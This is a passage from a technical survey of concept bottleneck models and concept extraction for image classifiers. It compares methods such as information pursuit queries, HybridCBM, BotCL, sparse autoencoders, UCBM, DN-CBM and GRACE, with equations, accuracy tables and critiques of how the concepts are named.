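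$$v\cdot x=c\,(t\cdot x)+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,(r\cdot x),$$

and replacing the vector with the phrase deletes the second term. Even at a similarity of 0.8, that term has a coefficient of 0.6. Whether the loss matters depends on what $r$ picks up. If $r\cdot x$ is about the same for all classes, the phrase works as well as the vector, but in the example it carried the whole difference between the birds. Another query near "long bill" would have recovered it, provided that the pool contained such a phrase.

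### Keeping every query on a word during training

Instead of replacing the vectors once at the end, Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, keep each query on a phrase throughout training. Information pursuit is a relative of the CBM that works like the game of twenty questions. The model asks whether an image shows a certain concept, gets a yes or a no, and uses the answers so far to choose the next question. Ideally, it asks the question $q$ whose answer would reveal the most about the label $Y$,

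$$q_{k+1}=\arg\max_{q}\ I\bigl(q(X);Y\mid \text{answers to } q_1,\dots,q_k\bigr).$$

One small network learns to choose the questions, and another predicts the label from the answers. The explanation of a prediction is the list of questions and answers that led to it.

Earlier versions took their questions from people or a language model. Kolek and colleagues learn them from a pool $\mathcal U$ of about 300,000 phrases. They obtained many of these by giving a language model captions of everyday photographs and asking which visual concepts the scenes might contain. Each question has a trainable vector $\theta_i$, but the model only ever uses the nearest phrase,

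$$q^{(\theta_i)}=\arg\min_{q\in\mathcal U}\lVert\theta_i-q\rVert^2 .$$

This step has no useful gradient, because a small change in $\theta_i$ usually leaves the nearest phrase the same. Kolek and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, a standard workaround. The model computes its prediction with the phrase, then applies the phrase's gradient to $\theta_i$ as if the two were the same vector. Repeated updates move $\theta_i$ until a different phrase is nearest, which changes the question.

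In the two-bird example, the classifier would receive 0.6 for both birds during training, and failing to distinguish them would raise the label loss. The updates that separate the birds increase the second coordinate of $\theta=(0.8,0.6)$. Once that coordinate passes 0.8, "long bill" becomes the nearest phrase, and the birds' scores become 0.8 and −0.8. Yan and colleagues' search cannot make this correction because it chooses a phrase only after the vectors have stopped changing.

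Changing the questions during training can undo what the network that chooses them has learned. It selects questions by their position in the list, and may have learned that question 17 is useful after a certain answer. If question 17 changes from "driver" to "van on the road", that pattern no longer applies. Kolek and colleagues therefore alternate between four updates to the networks and one to the questions. This gave 95.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.00% for updating everything together. The gain was about two points on birds and three on cars, but updating everything together did slightly better on CIFAR-100.

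The learned questions beat lists of the same length from a language model on all six datasets. Kolek and colleagues also measured what readability costs, by removing either the restriction to phrases or the restriction to yes-or-no answers:

| Dataset (questions asked) | Phrases, yes or no | Free vectors, yes or no | Phrases, graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10 (10) | 98.73% | 99.62% | 99.49% |
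| CIFAR-10 (10) | 95.12% | 97.42% | 96.92% |
| CIFAR-100 (50) | 75.20% | 79.93% | 82.45% |
| ImageNet-100 (50) | 83.99% | 84.92% | 87.73% |
| Birds (100) | 74.52% | 77.54% | 81.65% |
| Stanford Cars (100) | 82.39% | 82.06% | 87.20% |

Restricting the queries to phrases lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on the birds and 4.7 on CIFAR-100, but did not lower it on the cars. Restricting the answers to yes or no lowered accuracy considerably more on the four harder datasets. Some of the accuracy gained from graded answers may come from leakage.

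Kolek and colleagues argue that they improve accuracy without reducing interpretability, because every query is a known phrase. But a query's name may not fit the image. When their model classified a photograph of a jellyfish, the answer was yes for "spaghetti-like strands", which fits the tentacles, for "UFO", which loosely fits the round body, and for "anemone", which is wrong. Some of the phrases are also odd in themselves. During training, one query changed from "wide mouth" to "feeding mouth" and ended as "freight maul".

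The yes-or-no answers are also less informative than they seem, because each depends on how well the other queries match the image. Kolek and colleagues rescale CLIP's similarities for each image so that the worst-matching query gets 0 and the best-matching one gets 1, then count anything above 0.5 as a yes. Every image therefore has at least one yes and one no among its possible answers, whatever it shows, and replacing one query can change the answers to the others.

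### Vectors that a language model translates

A pool of phrases, however large, may lack a concept that a task needs. HybridCBM can learn concepts outside the pool. GPT-3.5 generates the fixed half of its concepts, and the other half are free vectors learned in training. Liu and colleagues then translate these vectors into words with a version of the language model GPT-2 that they trained to reverse CLIP's text encoder, so that it turns an embedding into a phrase.

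The translator returns a phrase for any vector, even one far from the embeddings of real text, so returning a phrase does not show that the phrase is accurate. Liu and colleagues therefore train the vectors with three additional losses. The first assigns several vectors to each class and pulls them towards that class's images and, to a limited extent, its name. The second keeps the vectors different from one another and from the fixed concepts. The third makes the learned vectors as a group resemble the embeddings of the fixed phrases.

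With only the first loss, the learned vectors for a bird species had an average similarity of about 0.72 to its name, compared with 0.19 for GPT-3.5's phrases. A vector that close to the name mostly restates the label. Adding the other two losses lowered the similarity to 0.40, still about twice that of GPT-3.5's phrases. It also raised the share of translations that GPT-4o rated relevant from 34.8% to 46.2%, nearly as high as the 48.5% for GPT-3.5's phrases.

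Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) later tested HybridCBM with a related measure in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* and found a wider gap. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each of the highest-scoring concepts for a bird photograph was relevant. The share rated relevant was 35.56% for HybridCBM and 58.77% for LaBo, although HybridCBM was the more accurate classifier, at 84.25% against 81.96%.

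HybridCBM's accuracy also rises steadily with the share of learned concepts. Averaged over ten datasets with ten concepts per class, it was 84.27% with fixed phrases only, 86.51% when learned vectors made up 60% of the concepts, and 87.13% with learned vectors only. A linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings, with no concepts, scored 87.09%. Liu and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the learned concepts fill gaps in the fixed list. But the linearity problem could also explain it, so the figures do not show that the list lacked concepts a person would recognize.

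### How a query finds an image region

The methods so far compare a query with one embedding for the whole image. To anchor a query to a region, a model needs a separate feature vector for each small patch of the image, which most backbones compute along the way. Attention then selects the patches that match the query. Let the rows of $Z$ be the patch features. Two learned matrices turn them into keys $K=ZW_K$, which the query is compared with, and values $V=ZW_V$, which hold the content to pass on. For query $q_i$ with $d_k$ entries,

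$$\alpha_i=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Kq_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad e_i=V^{\top}\alpha_i .$$

The softmax function turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one, and $e_i$ is the weighted average of the values. If the comparisons between the query and an image's three patches are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and $e_i$ mostly describes the first patch. A heat map of the weights over the image shows which patches best match the query.

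Because the weights always add up to one, the softmax cannot express that a concept is absent. If no patch matches and all three comparisons are −5, each patch still gets a weight of one third. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, avoid this in their system, BotCL, with a different normalisation that lets all the weights fall close to zero. BotCL has no text encoder and no list of phrases. It learns a vector for each of 50 concepts and computes the attention $a_\kappa$ for concept $\kappa$ over the patches of an ordinary image network. The concept score is

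$$t_\kappa=\tanh\Bigl(\sum_m a_{\kappa m}\Bigr),$$

where $m$ runs over the patches, and a linear layer predicts the class from the 50 scores. If the weights had to add up to one, every concept would get the same score of $\tanh(1)\approx0.76$ in every image.

The heat map alone does not guarantee a coherent concept, since a query could attend to beaks in one photograph and feet in the next. BotCL discourages this with two losses. Let $v_\kappa=Fa_\kappa$ be the features under the attention for concept $\kappa$, where $F$ holds the patch features, and let $\mathcal H_\kappa$ be the set of these vectors from the images in a training batch that have an above-average score for the concept. The consistency loss,

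$$\ell_{\text{con}}=-\frac1k\sum_{\kappa}\sum_{v_\kappa,v'_\kappa\in\mathcal H_\kappa}\frac{\cos(v_\kappa,v'_\kappa)}{|\mathcal H_\kappa|(|\mathcal H_\kappa|-1)},$$

falls when the same concept picks out similar features in different images. The distinctiveness loss,

$$\ell_{\text{dis}}=\sum_{\kappa\neq\kappa'}\frac{\cos(\bar v_\kappa,\bar v_{\kappa'})}{k(k-1)},$$

falls when the average features $\bar v_\kappa$ of different concepts point in different directions. A further loss encourages images of the same class to have similar lists of scores and images of different classes to have different ones.

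BotCL classified 74.0% of the bird photographs correctly, slightly more than the 73.1% of an ordinary classifier with the same kind of backbone. On the first 200 classes of ImageNet, BotCL's accuracy was 79.5% and the ordinary classifier's was 78.6%. With more than 200 classes, BotCL was less accurate than the ordinary classifier, and training tended to fail when Wang and colleagues set the number of concepts too high.

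On the bird images and ImageNet, the consistency and distinctiveness losses hardly affected accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that different sets of concepts can support classification about equally well, as the algebra of scrambled directions would suggest. To examine the concepts directly, they created images of simple shapes, where combinations of five shapes determine the label and ten others are distractions. BotCL reached 99.8% accuracy with 15 concepts, but many of its concepts covered more than one shape. It scored 0.744 on a purity scale where 1 means that each concept covers a single shape. Clusters of the backbone's features scored 0.978 on purity, but a classifier using them was only 74.7% accurate.

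A heat map shows where a concept is in an image, but not which property it represents. If a query highlights a bird's head, the concept might be the head's colour, its shape or a ring around the eye. Switching the concept off and seeing what changes can help identify the property. For a yellow-headed blackbird, Wang and colleagues set the score of the concept that highlighted the head to zero and searched for the images with the most similar remaining scores. More black-headed birds appeared among the results, which suggests that the concept represents colour. In a user study, most participants also found something consistent in the highlighted regions.

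### Reading the words from captions or reports

Medical images often come with text that describes them, such as a radiologist's report. *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models* (Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) uses such text to link learned visual concepts to words. Its system, XCB, trains two bottleneck models side by side, one on images and one on the accompanying texts. Both have the same number of yes-or-no concepts and predict the same labels. An additional loss, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, penalizes differences between the two models' concept probabilities. This discourages the image model from using patterns that the text model cannot detect in the report. After training, the image model works without text.

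In the text model, each concept has a learned query that attends to the words of a report, just as BotCL's queries attend to image patches. The words that receive the most attention from a query, averaged over many reports, become candidate names for its concept. In a test with coloured shapes, the top words for one concept were "triangular" and "quadratic". Its scores were high for squares and low for triangles, so the two words together described the range of shapes it measured, and either word alone would have been a misleading name.

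Alukaev and colleagues also make the queries compete for words. They first normalise the attention to each word across the queries, so that more attention from one query leaves less for the others, and then normalise across the words. An extra query collects irrelevant words, and an extra token for each query allows that query to match nothing in the report.

Disentanglement is the degree to which each learned concept captures at most one known attribute. On the coloured shapes, XCB scored 0.78 for disentanglement, against 0.60 for an ordinary network and 0.50 for a standard CBM. Its F1 score, a measure of classification quality, was 0.96, against 1.00 for both others. On the birds, XCB's lead in disentanglement over the ordinary network was smaller, with scores of 0.21 and 0.18. On chest x-rays, all the models scored close to zero on disentanglement.

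The ablations only partly support the design. Making the concepts strictly yes-or-no raised disentanglement by 0.14. The competition for words, which was meant to separate the concepts, lowered disentanglement by 0.07 and F1 by 0.18.

Only the x-rays came with human-written text. Rules generated the captions for the shapes, and Alukaev and colleagues built the bird captions from the dataset's attribute labels, turning a label for beak shape into "this bird has dagger beak shape". The bird experiment therefore still relied on human annotation. With real reports, the method can only name what radiologists mention, so a feature they routinely omit would be hard to learn as a concept.

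### Discovering a concept and locating a named one

CoAt-CBM, by Zhong and colleagues, uses attention to locate predefined concepts in an image. GPT-3.5 first writes the concepts from descriptions of each class that the researchers collected from websites. Each concept $i$ then gets its own learnable query, which gathers the relevant image patches into an embedding $e_i$ using the softmax formula above. The concept score is the cosine similarity between $e_i$ and the text embedding of the concept's name. Training changes how each query weights the patches, but it doesn't add concepts to the list.

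The methods therefore differ in what a query can find:

| System | What training determines | Where the words come from | Can it find an unlisted concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attributes (Yan and colleagues) | Which phrases to keep | GPT-3's pool | No |
| Information-pursuit queries (Kolek and colleagues) | Which phrases to ask about | A pool of about 300,000 phrases | No |
| HybridCBM (Liu and colleagues) | New directions beside fixed phrases | A translator, after training | Yes |
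| BotCL (Wang and colleagues) | Recurring patterns in image regions | A person who looks at the regions | Yes |
| XCB (Alukaev and colleagues) | Patterns that images and texts share | The training texts | Yes, if the texts mention it |
| CoAt-CBM (Zhong and colleagues) | Where to look for each phrase | GPT-3.5's list | No |

Locating named concepts works well for classification. CoAt-CBM reached 89.13% accuracy on the birds, compared with 84.25% for HybridCBM and 85.48% for a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings. Giving each concept its own query helped, as accuracy fell to 86.28% with only one query for every ten concepts.

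Attaching a name to a query does not by itself make the query follow the name. Zhong and colleagues also use a loss that raises the scores of the concepts on the correct class's list above all others,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{i}\exp(s_i/\tau)},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of concept $i$, $P$ contains the concepts listed for the image's class, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Without this loss, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost the same, at 98.43% instead of 98.51%. But the share of top-scoring concepts that GPT-4o judged relevant to the image fell from 89.64% to 9.88%. CLIP's own similarities, with no trained queries at all, scored 37.98%. Training the queries on labels alone had made the named scores less faithful to their names than they were to begin with.

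A weakness of the loss that repairs this is that $P$ depends only on the class. If the list for a species includes yellow feet, training raises that score for every photograph of the species, even when a branch hides the feet. The query can reduce the loss by using features of the head that identify the species, so the score for yellow feet can come to indicate the species instead of the feet. GPT-4o's judgements are some evidence against this, as it accepted 72.49% of the top concepts on the bird images. But it judged only whether each concept fits the image, so we can't tell from its judgements whether the query used the right part of the image.

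## Extracting concept directions from a vision backbone

Extraction looks for directions that recur in the features a backbone computes for many images, without starting from a list of phrases or a set of class labels. Each direction gives every image a score, and working out what the score means is a later step.

A single unit in the backbone often responds to several unrelated things, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes. This makes individual units hard to use as concepts, even though they are the simplest candidates. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more concepts than it has units by representing each concept as a direction spread across many units. Extraction methods are designed to recover those directions.

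### Dictionaries and codes

Let $A$ be a table with one row for each of $N$ images, containing the $p$ numbers that the backbone computes for that image. Dictionary learning approximates the table by a product of two smaller or sparser ones,

$$\min_{U,C}\;\lVert A-UC\rVert_F^2,$$

where the squared norm adds up the squared errors over all entries. Each row of the dictionary $C$ is a concept direction. Each row of $U$ is the code of one image, which gives the amount of each direction needed to rebuild the image's features.

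On its own, this objective has the same weakness as a label loss, because a scrambled dictionary fits as well as a readable one. Extraction methods therefore add constraints. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, set out four common choices:

| Method | Constraint | Code of one image |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | One entry of each code is 1 and the rest are 0 | Exactly one concept |
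| Principal component analysis | The directions are at right angles | Any mixture, including negative amounts |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | Neither $U$ nor $C$ has negative entries | Concepts that only add up |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | An encoder computes the code, and most entries are 0 | A few concepts from a large dictionary |

Principal component analysis can assign an image a negative amount of a concept, such as minus two units of furry texture, which is hard to interpret. Non-negative matrix factorization doesn't allow negative amounts, so directions can't cancel each other, and each direction used to describe an image must account for part of its features. The method needs features without negative values. An ordinary ResNet provides them because it sets negative values to zero just before its final pooling step, but CLIP's embeddings contain negative values.

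An SAE has no such requirement. For a feature vector $a$, the version that Rao and colleagues use computes a code $u$ and a reconstruction $\hat a$,

$$u=\max(0,\,W_E^{\top}a),\qquad \hat a=W_D^{\top}u,$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert \hat a-a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j u_j .$$

The rows of $W_D$ are the concept directions, the first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large codes. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), SAEs typically have 2 to over 100 times as many units as the features have dimensions, sometimes more than 100,000 units. *Position* (2025) explains that a large dictionary is combined with small codes because a dataset may span many concepts while a single image contains only a few.

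For example, a dictionary might contain the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and an image might have the feature vector $(1.2,1.6)$. One code for this vector uses 1.2 units of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, and another uses 2 units of the third. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is $2.8\lambda$ for the first code and $2\lambda$ for the second, so the second code, which has a single active concept, has the lower loss.

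The penalty also lowers the scores slightly. If $\lambda=0.2$, a score of $s$ on the third direction gives a loss of $(2-s)^2+0.2s$, which is lowest at $s=1.9$, not 2. A stronger penalty gives sparser codes but larger reconstruction errors. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of each code.

The encoder has to compute the sparse code in one step, which is difficult. If each unit's encoder weights equal its direction, the three scores for $(1.2,1.6)$ are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the reconstruction is twice as long as it should be. If the weights are instead $(1,-0.75)$ for the first unit and $(-4/3,\,1)$ for the second, both units give 0 for this image and still give 1 for their own directions, so the reconstruction is correct. But in the formula above, no weights let the third unit fire for its own direction and give 0 for the other two. To give a positive score for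 $(0.6,0.8)$, at least one of its two weights must be positive, so the unit also fires for $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a slower search instead. It trains an SAE on each dataset, then decomposes every image over a pool of candidate concepts by orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm picks the direction that best matches the feature vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder. In the example, it would pick the third direction and stop. On real images, the number of active concepts is tuned for good reconstruction, and the smallest number tested is 650, far too many for a person to read.

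### UCBM finds a dictionary for each dataset

*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) presents an unsupervised concept bottleneck model, or UCBM. The method applies non-negative matrix factorization to the features just before a trained network's classifier, separately for each dataset. The number of concepts is a multiple of the number of classes, with 3,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 200 for the 200 bird species, and 1,825 for the 365 kinds of scene in Places365.

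UCBM keeps the dictionary and discards the codes. The score of concept $j$ for an image with features $a_i$ is a cosine similarity,

$$s_{ij}=\frac{a_i\cdot c_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert c_j\rVert},$$

where $c_j$ is the concept's direction. This loses the sparsity of the code. In the example above, the three scores for $(1.2,1.6)$ are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, although one direction is enough to rebuild the vector. On ImageNet, all 3,000 concepts influence every prediction until a gate cuts the number to 42 on average.

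To show what a concept stands for, UCBM displays the image crops whose features have the highest cosine similarity to it. Schrodi and colleagues tested some concepts by editing photographs. Removing the blade from a picture of a chainsaw lowered the score of the concept whose crops showed saw blades from about 0.5 to 0.25. Removing an ostrich's head and neck, a rabbit's ears or a guitar's neck also lowered the scores of matching concepts. These results suggest that the scores depend on the right part of the image, although half of the saw-blade score remained after the blade was removed.

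Schrodi and colleagues looked at the nine best-matching crops for each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet concepts and judged that 12 of the concepts mixed unrelated things. However, the best matches are the most favourable evidence for a concept, and a direction whose top nine crops are coherent could still match other things moderately well.

Without the gate, UCBM's accuracy was 79.80% on ImageNet (80.9% for the original network), 75.15% on birds (76.7%) and 52.41% on Places365 (53.69%). The directions therefore preserve most of the information the networks use to tell classes apart. But ResNet-50, the ImageNet backbone, has only 2,048 features, so 3,000 directions could span the whole feature space even if they were meaningless. The bird model has fewer concepts than features, but its backbone had already been trained to classify the same 200 species. The original classifier uses only one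 direction per species, so 200 concepts could reproduce its decisions without representing any part or colour.

Some of the ImageNet concepts may be close to class names. UCBM typically relies on a single concept to recognize a class such as goldfish, piggy bank or umbrella. Factorization uses no labels, but the backbones in all three main experiments were trained with the labels of the dataset used in that experiment, so their features may already group images by class.

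The accuracy figures also don't measure how stable the concepts are. Schrodi and colleagues trained each classifier three times on the same discovered concepts, and the results without the gate varied by less than 0.04 points. A second factorization could find different directions that give about the same accuracy.

### DN-CBM finds one dictionary for every task

Rao and colleagues call their system DN-CBM, after the title *Discover-then-Name*. They train its SAE on CC3M, about three million captioned web images, without using the captions. Their main backbone is CLIP's ResNet-50, which outputs 1,024 numbers per image. They tried dictionaries 2, 4 and 8 times that size and five sparsity penalties, and chose the largest dictionary, with 8,192 units, and the weakest penalty.

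Rao and colleagues chose the settings by checking how accurately CLIP could classify ImageNet photographs from the reconstructed features and the class names. ImageNet labels therefore influenced the settings, though not the training. ImageNet is also one of the four datasets on which they tested the finished model.

After training, the SAE stays frozen. For a new image, the encoder's outputs $u$ are the concept scores, and a unit that detects nothing outputs exactly zero. A new task only requires training a linear classifier on these scores. Because all tasks use the same dictionary, a person who has learned what a unit means can use that knowledge on another dataset. For instance, the unit later named "asleep" picked out sleeping animals of different species in several image collections.

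Sharing the dictionary reduced accuracy only slightly on these datasets. DN-CBM reached 72.9% on ImageNet and 53.5% on Places365, compared with 73.3% and 53.4% for linear classifiers on CLIP's own features. Choosing the best SAE settings for each dataset, with CC3M still as the training data, raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 points. A general dictionary is most likely to be inadequate for distinguishing closely related classes. ImageNet includes some of these, such as dog breeds, but none of the four datasets is devoted to them.

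### Units that never fire and concepts that split

Some units in an SAE can become dead during training. If $W_E^{\top}a$ is negative for a unit on every training image, its output and gradient are always zero, so training cannot change its weights. Resampling, a standard countermeasure, restarts dead units with new weights. Rao and colleagues do this every ten passes through the data. They do not report how many dead units remained, but they had to filter out inactive units in one of their evaluations.

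In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined a much larger SAE, with 65,536 units trained on ImageNet features from a late layer of CLIP. They scored each unit on interpretability and steerability. Interpretability measures how closely the unit's activity over many images follows CLIP's similarity scores between those images and the best-matching phrase. Steerability measures whether the unit can change the output of LLaVA, a multimodal language model that uses the same image encoder. To test this, they gave LLaVA a blank white image, set the unit to a fixed value, asked for a one-word description and compared the answer with the unit's phrase.

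About 36% of the units scored below average in both interpretability and steerability, and Kulkarni and colleagues describe these units as largely inactive. But about 61% of all units were below average in interpretability and 56% in steerability, so 34% would be below average in both if the two scores were unrelated. The 36% figure is therefore better evidence that the scores are largely unrelated than that these units are inactive. Only 19% of the units were above average in both, so a concept with a clear meaning often has little influence on LLaVA's output.

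Splitting is a different problem, which the sparsity penalty can cause. In the worked example, suppose $(1,0)$ stands for trees and $(0,1)$ for ornaments. A Christmas tree with the features $(1.2,1.6)$ contains both, but the penalty is lower if a third unit represents the combination. The score for "tree" can then be zero for a photograph of a Christmas tree. In an SAE with more units, a larger number of common combinations can have their own units.

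Rao and colleagues found two units that matched the word "tree", one for Christmas trees and one for trees in fields. Two others matched "bridge", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. These distinctions are sensible, and more specific names would separate the units. But splitting a concept across units complicates interventions, because a person who wants to tell the model that there is no tree has to find every tree unit. When Rao and colleagues compared their units with labelled scene attributes, they merged the units that shared a name and used the highest score among them.

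### Wanted concepts that are missing

Even a large dictionary may lack a concept that someone needs. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their SAE did not find fine-grained concepts such as the body parts of birds, which they attribute to the size and content of CC3M. For example, they trained a model to tell landbirds from waterbirds with five concepts per class. The landbird concepts were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and the fragment "clic", and the waterbird concepts were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". None describes a beak or a foot, and several describe the background.

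Kulkarni and colleagues measured how much of several ready-made concept lists their SAE covered. They used CLIP-Dissect, a tool that assigns each unit the best-matching phrase from a list, and counted how many different phrases it assigned:

| Concept list | Phrases | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Broden, a set of simple attributes and objects | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM's list for ImageNet | 4,729 | 72.8% |
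| A second ImageNet list, DECIDER | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words, short list | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| Common English words, long list | 20,000 | 28.0% |

Between 27% and 45% of the phrases on the two ImageNet lists had no corresponding unit, although the SAE was trained on ImageNet and had far more units than either list had phrases. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that an SAE cannot guarantee coverage of the concepts a user wants. They also ask whether the missing concepts are partly due to splitting, as in language models, where units for "algebra" and "geometry" may replace one for "math".

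The percentages probably exaggerate the gaps, because each unit gets only one phrase. If a list contains both "car" and "automobile", one of them can be assigned to every relevant unit, and the other is then counted as missing. Many common English words also have no visual meaning. The table uses the same SAE throughout, but the number of phrases covered rises from 1,153 on the shortest list to 5,596 on the longest, while the share falls. CLIP-Dissect can also inflate coverage, because it assigns the best available phrase even when the match is poor.

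### Adding concepts to an extracted dictionary

The concept bottleneck SAE of Kulkarni and colleagues combines extraction with a list. They first delete the units with the lowest sum of interpretability and steerability, keeping 30,000 of the 65,536. They then add a new unit for each wanted phrase that the remaining units do not cover. For a feature vector $v$, the new units compute scores $c=E_c(v-b)$, and the reconstruction is

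$$\hat v=D'z'+D_c\,\mathrm{top}_5(c)+b .$$

Here $z'$ is the code from the remaining units, $D'$ contains their directions, $D_c$ contains the new directions, and $b$ is a constant vector. Only the five highest new scores contribute to the reconstruction.

The old units stay frozen while the new ones learn from three losses. The first is the reconstruction error, which is included because deleting units removed information. The second trains the new scores to match CLIP's similarities between images and phrases, using the same cubed comparison as Label-free CBM. The third feeds $\hat v$ back through $E_c$ and compares the resulting scores with the same similarities. This trains the new directions to detectably affect the reconstruction, so that changing a score can change the output of a model that uses the reconstruction.

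With LLaVA, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244. Most of the gain came from deleting old units, since the 30,000 that remained already averaged 0.238. The new units averaged 0.323, but the interpretability score may favor them because it compares them with a CLIP model and they were trained to imitate another CLIP model. In one of the two steerability tests, the new units scored 0.231, lower than the remaining old units at 0.263 but higher than the deleted ones at 0.144.

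The added units give every wanted phrase a score but, as in Label-free CBM, a score that imitates CLIP's similarities does not mean that the backbone represents the concept distinctly. Kulkarni and colleagues tested their method on steering text and image generators, not on classification, so the results do not show whether the repaired dictionary would make a better CBM.

### Parts with attributes

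Another way to avoid splitting is to separate what a part is from how it looks. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, do this with DINOv2, a backbone trained on images alone. Their system describes a photograph using at most 16 concepts from a dictionary of 1,024, each tied to a region. The dictionary consists of prototypes $w_n$, which are learned reference vectors that the system compares with the features $z_u$ at each location $u$,

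$$A_{n,u}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert z_u-w_n\rVert^2)}{\sum_m \exp(-\lVert z_u-w_m\rVert^2)} .$$

DisParQ scores each concept $n$ by averaging $A_{n,u}$ over all locations. It keeps the 16 concepts with the highest scores and assigns each location to the closest of them, which applies the constraint of K-means clustering to locations instead of whole images. During training, a balancing step spreads the images across the prototypes, which helps prevent any from going unused.

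K-means would discard the difference between a region and its prototype, so all wheels would look the same. DisParQ averages the features of the region to get $\bar z_n$ and computes

$$r_n=\frac{\bar z_n}{\lVert \bar z_n\rVert}-\frac{w_n}{\lVert w_n\rVert}.$$

It then replaces $r_n$ with the closest match from a set of learned codes for that concept. The matched code is an attribute, such as the type of wheel, so a new type of wheel can get a new attribute instead of a separate concept.

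A small decoder network receives only the concepts, their attributes and their locations, and must reproduce DINOv2's embedding of the whole image. A linear classifier on the reproduced embeddings reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2's own embeddings. On four datasets of birds, cars, dogs and flowers, accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points.

This accuracy depends on the complete description, which includes the attributes and the layout of the regions as well as the 16 scores. The decoder combines all of this nonlinearly, so the contribution of a single concept is harder to read than in a linear CBM. The evidence that the concepts represent parts comes from a separate test, in which the system had to find the same part in other images. Pardyl and colleagues report that DisParQ beat other unsupervised methods on most measures, by up to 5.9 points on birds. Its concepts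 thus cover some of the bird parts that DN-CBM lacked, but DisParQ uses a separate model for each dataset, whereas DN-CBM uses one dictionary for all of them.

### Decomposition over a fixed vocabulary

Since CLIP-like models place images and words in one space, the dictionary can also consist of word embeddings from the start. Only the codes then remain to be found. An earlier method called SpLiCE does this separately for each image. With an image embedding $z$ and a matrix $T$ whose rows are the embeddings of the vocabulary, it looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

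$$\lVert z-T^{\top}w\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 ,$$

which is the SAE's objective with a fixed dictionary and no encoder.

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, object that the modality gap prevents any mixture of word embeddings from fully rebuilding an image embedding. They add that solving for one image at a time ignores how images relate to one another. Their method, GRACE, starts with the cosine similarities between an image and every word. A small network scales down the irrelevant ones, and a softmax turns the rest into positive weights $w_i$ that add up to one. The reconstruction of image $i$ is

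$$\tilde z_i=Q^{\top}T^{\top}w_i ,$$

where $Q$ is a learned orthogonal matrix. It rotates or reflects all the word embeddings together, which moves them towards the images without changing the angles between them.

GRACE does not require $\tilde z_i$ to equal $z_i$. One loss makes each reconstruction more similar to its own image than to the others in the batch, and another minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\bigl(\cos(\tilde z_i,\tilde z_j)-\cos(z_i,z_j)\bigr)^2 .$$

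If two kitchen videos have a similarity of 0.9, for example, their reconstructions should have a similarity close to 0.9. Additional losses favour codes that use few words and are similar for related inputs, such as videos from the same location. Training therefore also uses information about which inputs are related.

Peirone and colleagues report that GRACE's decompositions agree better with human perception, with a gain of 10.6% on one benchmark. They also criticise SAEs for leaving interpretation to a later naming step, which may produce overly broad labels. GRACE avoids that step because every score has a name from the start, but it cannot discover a concept outside its vocabulary. If no listed word describes a pattern in an image, the weights must still add up to one, and the pattern can only appear as a mixture of words for other things.

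## Naming and annotating the extracted directions

An SAE gives each unit a direction but no name. A name such as "bridge" is a hypothesis about what makes the unit fire. The name is too broad if the unit fires only for suspension bridges, and too narrow if it also fires for railway tracks. It can also be wrong because the unit might be responding to something else, such as the river under the bridge. Renaming the units does not change the predictions of a model that uses the units' own scores, so a wrong name cannot be detected from accuracy.

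### The nearest word

Rao and colleagues name DN-CBM's units with CLIP's text encoder alone. They embed the 20,000 most common English words and give each unit the word whose embedding is closest to its direction $p_c$,

$$s_c=\arg\max_{v\in\mathcal V}\;\cos\bigl(p_c,\,T(v)\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary and $T(v)$ is the embedding of word $v$. If unit $c$ is the only active one and has a score of 1, the SAE's reconstruction is exactly $p_c$. The direction is therefore what the embedding of an image with this concept and nothing else should look like, and CLIP's training places such an image near a matching text. The method needs no images and no language model, but it only works if the backbone shares its space with a text encoder.

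The names depend heavily on the vocabulary. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the list, the names of the two bridge units became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a prominent arch bridge, and Lisbon has a prominent suspension bridge. Removing "tree" changed the names of the two tree units to "ornaments" and "branches". The units had not changed, but an explanation mentioning Prague would suggest that the model had recognised a city.

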